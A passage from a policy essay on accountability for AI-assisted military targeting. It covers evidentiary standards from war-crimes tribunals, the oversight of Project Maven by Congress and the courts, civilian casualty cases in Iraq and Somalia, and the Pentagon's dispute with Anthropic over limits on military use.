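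Tolimir could also dispute what the images showed. SENSE's *Tolimir's War of Images* reports that he questioned the former chief investigator about them and played clips from a feature film, arguing that "fabricated scenes" misrepresented events. The American condition prevented him from asking how the images were produced, which would have been the more useful question if someone had altered them.

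In the Popović case, defence lawyers objected that the dates had been removed from the images. They also argued that such images had misled the United Nations about weapons of mass destruction. The judges admitted the images anyway, because they thought these objections affected how much weight the evidence should be given, not whether it was admissible. They later found that extensive expert evidence made up for the missing dates.

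This approach is sensible for an inquiry into a strike, which should examine an imperfect log and then decide how far to trust it. The age of evidence also affects its weight. In a 2019 judgment against the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda, the International Criminal Court considered images taken more than a month after an attack of limited use for showing what it had destroyed. At Minab, by contrast, planners reportedly relied on imagery about seven years old.

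### What an inquiry into an AI-informed strike could ask for

Logan draws three lessons from these cases: *corroboration*, *contestability* and *authenticity*. They build on Deeks's idea of explaining a system from outside the model. The table lists a request based on each one.

| Lesson | What it requires | What an inquiry could ask for | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Several sources support the same finding | Intelligence that does not depend on the system or its data | Sources that copy one another |
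| Contestability | Opponents can test the evidence and the method | An expert who can rerun the system or test it with other cases | A deleted model, trade secrets or no access to the inputs |
| Authenticity | The evidence is what its supplier claims | A protected record of inputs, versions, outputs and approvals | A record that its owner can rewrite |

Suppose software recommended attacking a warehouse, and the strike killed people packing flour. The record shows that version 4 of the model scored the warehouse 81, above the threshold of 70, based on three reports of weapons deliveries. An officer opened the file at 6:31 and approved the target at 6:32.

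The inquiry first looks for independent intelligence. It finds that two of the three reports repeat the same informant's claim, and that drone video from the previous day shows workers unloading sacks. An outside expert then reruns version 4 with the same inputs and again gets a score of 81. When the expert removes the duplicate report, so that the system no longer counts one claim twice, the score falls to 62, which would have kept the warehouse off the list.

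The inquiry has established what went wrong without examining the model's internal calculations. It can now ask who was supposed to remove duplicate reports, who had seen the video, and why the officer spent only a minute on the file. The answers might show that several people were responsible.

The rerun is possible only if the force has kept the exact version of the model and its settings. Keeping these is harder if the force replaces its models often or runs them on a supplier's computers, where the supplier may retire an old version. Some models also give different answers to the same question, so the expert may have to run the case many times and report how often the warehouse scores above 70. Logan suggests that competing systems could generate counterfactuals, which would help if the original model were no longer available. But a second model can show only that a different result was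 possible, which doesn't explain how the first model produced its result.

A record also needs protection against later changes. A common method is to calculate a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit it with an outside body as soon as the system creates the record. Investigators can later recalculate the hash and compare it with the deposited one. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the deposit, but not that its contents were true. For example, the false entry for the school in Minab would have produced a match every year.

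International courts tend to treat an unaltered email or satellite image as a document, but an enhanced sound recording as forensic evidence that an expert must explain. In discussing authenticity, Logan proposes deciding at what point AI data count as altered in this sense. An entry recording that a recommendation appeared at 6:10 could reasonably count as a document. The recommendation itself results from extensive processing, so an inquiry should treat it as forensic evidence and expect someone to defend the method behind it.

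In *Assessments of liability for violations of international law*, Stamp (2021) argues that besides technical records, a court needs to know what the people who commissioned and developed a system did and decided at each stage, and why. For the warehouse, the evidence might include a tester's email warning about duplicate reports and a manager's reply that the fix could wait.

### Evidence about a decision, and a system inside it

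The laboratory that matched the DNA had nothing to do with the killings, whereas an AI that recommends a target contributes to the decision under investigation, so investigators also have to explain its errors. The tribunal tried people, and its methods offer no way to question or punish a machine, although Logan sometimes writes about holding AI itself accountable.

This difference matters less for the officer who used the system than for its developers. An inquiry can judge the officer by what the screen showed, what other information was available and how much time the officer had to check. To judge the developers, it must decide whether they should have foreseen the fault, which may require knowing more about why the model behaved as it did.

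The tribunal's evidence was also less opaque than the output of a deep-learning model can be. Judges could not follow every step of DNA matching, but scientists could, and they could explain the steps to each other. American officials presumably knew how their satellites worked. Experts on both sides may be unable to explain why a deep-learning model produced a particular output, so a debate between them will settle less.

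An inquiry can still test an AI system's performance. If an expert gives the system images of 100 schools and it labels 30 as military, the inquiry has good evidence that the system was unsafe to rely on, even if nobody can explain the errors. The right to contest the system's output is therefore still useful, but mainly as a right to test the system. Testing requires access, which the government or its supplier may refuse. Logan warns that companies could use trade secrets to limit a challenge, as the United States limited questions about its images.

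Of the tribunal's methods, corroboration transfers best to AI-informed decisions, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. It can also inform a commander's decision before an attack. Evidence gathered only after a strike can show what a building was, but the commander must still be judged by the sources available at the time.

The tribunal's approach to authenticity is the hardest part to apply to AI-informed strikes. The United States supplied the Srebrenica images as a third state, and the defendants could not have tampered with them. A state accused over its own strike holds the logs, the model and the list of people who approved the target. If a court accepted those records because an official source had supplied them, the accused would in effect be vouching for its own evidence. A simpler problem is that the state may supply nothing at all, as the Pentagon's refusal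 to release its report on Minab illustrates.

Trusting a reputable source can also discourage people from examining what it supplies. In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth warns that algorithmic tools may look more reliable than they are, because they seem objective and secrecy hides their errors. Logan's material shows how much a source's standing can matter. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon excluded WikiLeaks documents that it considered unverifiable, whereas the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted images whose origin the defence was not allowed to investigate. An inquiry should therefore use authentication only to establish where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it. Deciding whether to believe the record requires corroboration and a chance to challenge it.

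A court could let security-cleared experts, including at least one chosen to represent the victims, test a secret system in closed session. It could then publish their conclusions without the technical details. That would give a state less reason to withhold its records, though the process would still expose mistakes the state might prefer to hide.

The tribunal also had unusual help getting evidence and suspects. Its investigators could dig up graves in Bosnia, and NATO peacekeepers arrested Krstić and sent him to The Hague. An inquiry without such support could presume that missing records would have harmed the state's case, provided the state had a duty to keep them. Without this presumption, a state might be better off deleting a damaging log than preserving it. The presumption would suit a claim against a state, but in a criminal trial it would be unfair to an officer who had no say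 in what the army kept.

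## Public oversight of the Pentagon's targeting AI

An inquiry can count a missing log against a government only if it has the right to request the log. For American strikes, that right belongs mainly to Congress and the Pentagon's investigators and inspectors. The public they act for rarely knows when AI has helped choose a target, and people living in the areas struck have even less say.

### Reasons for a decision and explanations of a model

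Those who use force have *legitimacy* when their power is properly authorised, limited and justified to others. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the powerful must justify to those subject to their power what they use it for, how they use it, and why they are the right people to hold it. Good results can justify only the first. For the other two, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether the powerful follow proper procedures and have proper authority. Officials who rely on software must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the software's part in them.

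An explanation of the software is only part of what Lazar asks for. Suppose a model picks out a lorry in a village and an aircraft destroys it. A full explanation of the output might be that the lorry resembled earlier images of rocket carriers and had stopped at a known depot. The reasons for the attack would be different, for example that the United States was lawfully fighting the lorry's owners, that destroying the rockets was worth the danger to the family next door, and that waiting for the lorry to leave the village would have let it escape. The family could dispute each of those reasons even if they accepted the engineers' explanation of the model.

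An official may have good reasons for using a model that nobody can fully explain, if it did well in realistic tests and analysts checked its proposals against other evidence. An official could also use a fully transparent model to carry out a policy of accepting 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter.

Lazar's argument fits a tax office or a police force better than a foreign war, because taxpayers and suspects usually belong to the community that authorises the officials, and a Somali farmer under an American drone does not. Even if the United States does not govern him, it owes him more than compliance with the law of war, because its power to kill him is greater than most powers a government has over its own citizens and he cannot check whether it followed that law. If an American strike injured him, the United States would owe him at least an acknowledgement, its reasons and somewhere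 to complain.

### What optimisation can leave out

Renic (2026) warns in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that AI could also make leaders worse at giving reasons. He considers two principles from the just war tradition. A state should not start a war it has little prospect of winning, and it should not use limited force, such as a raid or a missile strike, that is likely to escalate. Both principles require forecasts, which machine learning seems well suited to provide. Renic admits that human leaders have a dismal record. They have gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration, and in 2022 Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

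His main objection is that forecasting success requires a definition of success, which data cannot provide. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. In Vietnam, American officials counted enemy dead and underestimated how long their opponents would keep fighting. Before NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, a model would probably have predicted a swift victory. That prediction would have been correct, but it would not have helped anyone judge whether Libya would hold together afterwards.

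Leaders made these mistakes without modern AI, so Renic's examples do not show that AI would make them more common. Leaders could also ask a model how likely a country is to collapse after a victory. His argument is more persuasive about how organisations choose what to measure. In 2025 Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Project Maven's image recognition, said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000 people who did the same work for the invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. These figures measure output and staffing, and a force that judges itself by them can improve on them every year without asking whether the extra strikes are worth making.

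### Opaque software inside secret institutions

Ashley Deeks calls the problem for public oversight a *double black box*. The inner box is the AI, whose workings its users may not understand. The outer box is the security agencies that use it and keep their decisions secret.

Democracies already deal with the outer box of government secrecy by having inspectors, government lawyers and legislators with security clearances ask the questions that the public cannot. AI weakens this arrangement because the officials they question may not know the answers. A cleared senator can ask why a building was on the target list, but a general who relied on an opaque model may be unable to give the reason. The senator may also not know enough about the model to ask how it performed in tests.

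Explainable AI would make a targeting model easier to understand but would not lift the secrecy around its use. The officer using the model might receive an excellent explanation that stayed classified for 30 years. But greater openness about strikes would not reveal why a model had misjudged a particular building.

The main American bodies that could look inside have different powers.

| Body | What it can do | Main limits |
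|---|---|---|
| Commanders and military lawyers | Stop a strike before it happens | They often depend on the same data as the people who proposed the target |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Examine records and question staff | The secretary of defense can block inquiries into sensitive operations, though Congress must learn of it |
| Committees of Congress | Hold hearings, demand documents and withhold money | They usually need a majority to compel an answer |
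| Federal courts | Rule on contracts and on people's legal rights | They generally refuse to judge military strikes |

The inspector general's independence has also become less secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

The courts' reluctance long predates AI. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied any link and sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, ruling that the decision to attack was a political question. If a model wrongly marked a family's house as a target, the family would probably face the same obstacle, however clear the evidence about the model.

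### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's most detailed policy on the subject, the directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive also requires all weapons to allow the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the United States favours in the UN talks.

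The directive leaves some important cases open. It lets a *semi-autonomous* weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, drones set out to attack such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft found it, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones hit something else.

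The directive covers only weapons, so Maven does not need the senior reviews. The reviews also do not clearly apply to AI agents that plan an operation and carry out several of its steps.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update that the White House ordered in June in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. The memorandum also requires annual reviews to keep up with changes in AI. Yearly revision would suit the technology, but it could also let officials relax the rules each year with little public debate. A law passed in 2023 provides a modest safeguard by requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change.

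The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the chain of command and not with outside regulators. The sentence that makes commanders "responsible and accountable" concerns the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, and it adds no accountability when a commander's software mistakes a foreign civilian for a fighter. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

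### What Congress has asked

Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on deference to machines support this warning. But a hearing with critics does not oblige the Pentagon to disclose anything, and members of the minority party can usually only write letters, as Democrats did after the strike on the school in Minab.

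In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) proposed, in *Questions for Congress*, questions for legislators to ask Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. It makes sense to treat the two subjects together, since a model's accuracy means little unless legislators also know what happens to its mistakes. An official required to testify under oath could, for example, say which checks Maven performs and which staff must do, how many of its proposals reviewers reject, and whether it records the warnings that commanders dismiss. The official could answer all of these questions without explaining the model's internal workings.

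A 2024 law already requires regular reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys. It does not cover software that only recommends targets. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would go further by requiring records of how targets are selected. Those records would help even if Congress rarely asked for them, because inspectors and military investigators could use them too.

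A separate law requires an annual report on civilians killed in American operations. In August the Pentagon accepted in that report that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) found that the Pentagon's report omitted dozens of other victims from that year. A duty to report deaths can therefore lead to a serious admission, but it still depends on the military investigating each allegation, and Congress does not learn from the report whether AI was involved.

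### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

A case in Iraq suggests that the military itself may not know whether AI contributed to a particular strike. On 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find the targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian.

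Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as the civilian in its title. When the journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson replied that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

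Both answers could be true, because if nobody records whether software helped to find a target, an investigation will find no indication that it did. But then the first answer is not evidence that people chose the target unaided. Airwars has examined hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that looked into the technology used in choosing the target.

Moore's remark is not proof either, because she spoke about the night's strikes in general, and analysts could have found this car without Maven. That uncertainty would be easy to avoid in future. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If the label stayed attached through every later stage of targeting, an investigator could learn from one line in the file whether AI had been involved.

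Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence in January 2025. It did not describe the circumstances of the strike or explain who would be held accountable for it, and his brother says the family received no payment from the United States. The brother asked for recognition and an apology, and an explanation of the model, even if one existed, would have done little to meet that request.

### Maven's first two years in Somalia

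Outsiders can still judge a targeting system by its results. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026) did this for American strikes in Somalia, where Airwars has recorded alleged strikes since 2007. It compared the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived there with the two years after. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose book is the source for much of Maven's early history, dates the arrival to December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures in the first three rows of the table, and the last row is derived from them.

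| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more frequent bombing and 19 from a higher average toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but that could be chance. If civilians were harmed in 9 of the first 64 strikes and 32 of the next 153, random variation alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

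Several other changes could also explain the results, since any of them could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without AI. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

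Maven could have contributed too, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. Manson reports that the first models correctly identified less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. They may have been more accurate in Somalia, because the developers had trained them on thousands of hours of video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

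A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the military could run this test, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The study therefore cannot show that AI killed more civilians. It does undermine the claim that AI has made American strikes safer, because supporters of that claim have published no comparable figures. Palantir told the journalists that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

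Studies of this kind are also becoming harder to do. By December 2026, the United States had carried out at least 104 air strikes in Somalia that year, a record (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). But Africa Command, which runs the strikes, stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Airwars can still collect local reports, but it can no longer compare them with the military's estimates and assessments.

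A witness or a document is more useful than figures on results for examining a single strike. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A passenger named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim, and the public learned of Maven's role only from Manson's book in 2026. An accurate account of how Maven detected the vehicle would not have settled whether the men were a threat.

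### Anthropic and the limits a supplier can set

Suppliers can also restrict how armed forces use AI. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a later court opinion to summarise what followed. Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove it.

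The government designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set one aside on 27 August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, and called the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems and those of its contractors.

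The majority in Washington thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. During the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The model's opacity helped the Pentagon, because the judges accepted unpredictability as a reason to distrust the product. But unpredictability is a reason for caution about every large language model, including whichever one replaced Claude, so the government's case against Anthropic in particular had to rest on distrust of the company.

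The case against supplier limits is partly about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential software reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander should not have to wonder during an operation whether a contract allows the next step. The democratic objection is that voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a company that can forbid a use of force could later demand one. In Lazar's terms, the company's rules may be good and still be made by people without proper authority.

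One argument for letting developers restrict military use of their models is that companies are ordinarily free to decide what they sell. A developer also knows better than most customers where its model fails, and may have good reason to think it is not reliable enough to choose targets on its own. A contract that allows "any lawful use" rules out only what the law already prohibits, and few laws contain rules written for AI. Until Congress passes more, restrictions in the developer's contract may be the only outside limit.

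That is more a reason to legislate than to leave the matter to suppliers. A contract is private, covers one product and lasts only as long as the customer accepts it. The June memorandum weakens this safeguard further by telling agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Also, the two disputed limits had little to do with how Maven worked in Iran. Claude helped staff who then approved the targets, so this use was not autonomous warfare under the usual definition. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have changed the checks on those targets.

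### What a survey of nine countries can show

The public seems more tolerant of military AI than the campaigns against "killer robots" might suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents judged three lethal and three non-lethal uses of military AI. In each group, the AI supported a decision in one use, acted with a person in the loop in another, and acted alone in the third.

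Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as the machine gained autonomy. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of military force. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI supported its military use more. The researchers suggest that some of them may consider military AI dangerous but necessary.

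These results do not make the Pentagon's use of Maven legitimate. The survey took place before the war with Iran, and most respondents probably knew little about any particular system. They may support lethal AI under human supervision on the assumption that the supervision works, which they cannot check. If secrecy hides failures, support that depends on not knowing about them is weak evidence of consent.

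The survey did not include Iranians, Iraqis or Somalis, who might have judged differently. Even if they had agreed with the majority, popularity would not make an unlawful strike lawful or give an official powers he or she lacks under the constitution. An unpopular decision can also be legitimate if the right body made it under public rules and gave its reasons. Legislators can still use surveys, and this one suggests that a law requiring human control over lethal force would match public opinion in all nine countries.

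### The case for secrecy and internal review

The military has good reasons to keep some of this from the public. An enemy who knew which features Maven looks for could hide them or build decoys. Decoys, snow and thick vegetation already reduce Maven's accuracy. Publishing the intelligence behind a target could expose an informant. Internal reviewers can see that material and stop a strike before it happens, whereas a journalist usually arrives months afterwards. Staff may also report their own mistakes more readily to a confidential safety office than to a public hearing.

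Internal review has sometimes worked. The Pentagon accepted that a civilian had died in the February 2024 strikes, and in its review of the Yemen strikes it acknowledged far more deaths than in most such reports. But Congress had ordered the Yemen report, and department officials had known about the Minab findings for months while the public was still waiting for them. Because internal reviewers work for the people they review, someone outside the department needs to notice if their conclusions are withheld.

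The reasons for secrecy apply to some facts much more than to others. Knowing the features a model uses or the sources behind a target can help an enemy. Knowing that software proposed 4,000 targets last year, that reviewers rejected 600, and that 30 of the resulting strikes killed civilians (the numbers are invented) would help very little. Error rates for particular terrain are a harder case because they could show an enemy where to hide, but the Pentagon could give them to congressional committees in closed session. Some secrets also become less valuable with time, and a law could set a date for releasing them unless an official gave Congress a specific reason for delay.

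Congress must approve the defence budget every year, so it will have regular chances to impose such terms. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a *program of record*, which gives it a lasting place in that budget. Congress could make part of Maven's funding conditional on receiving the figures.
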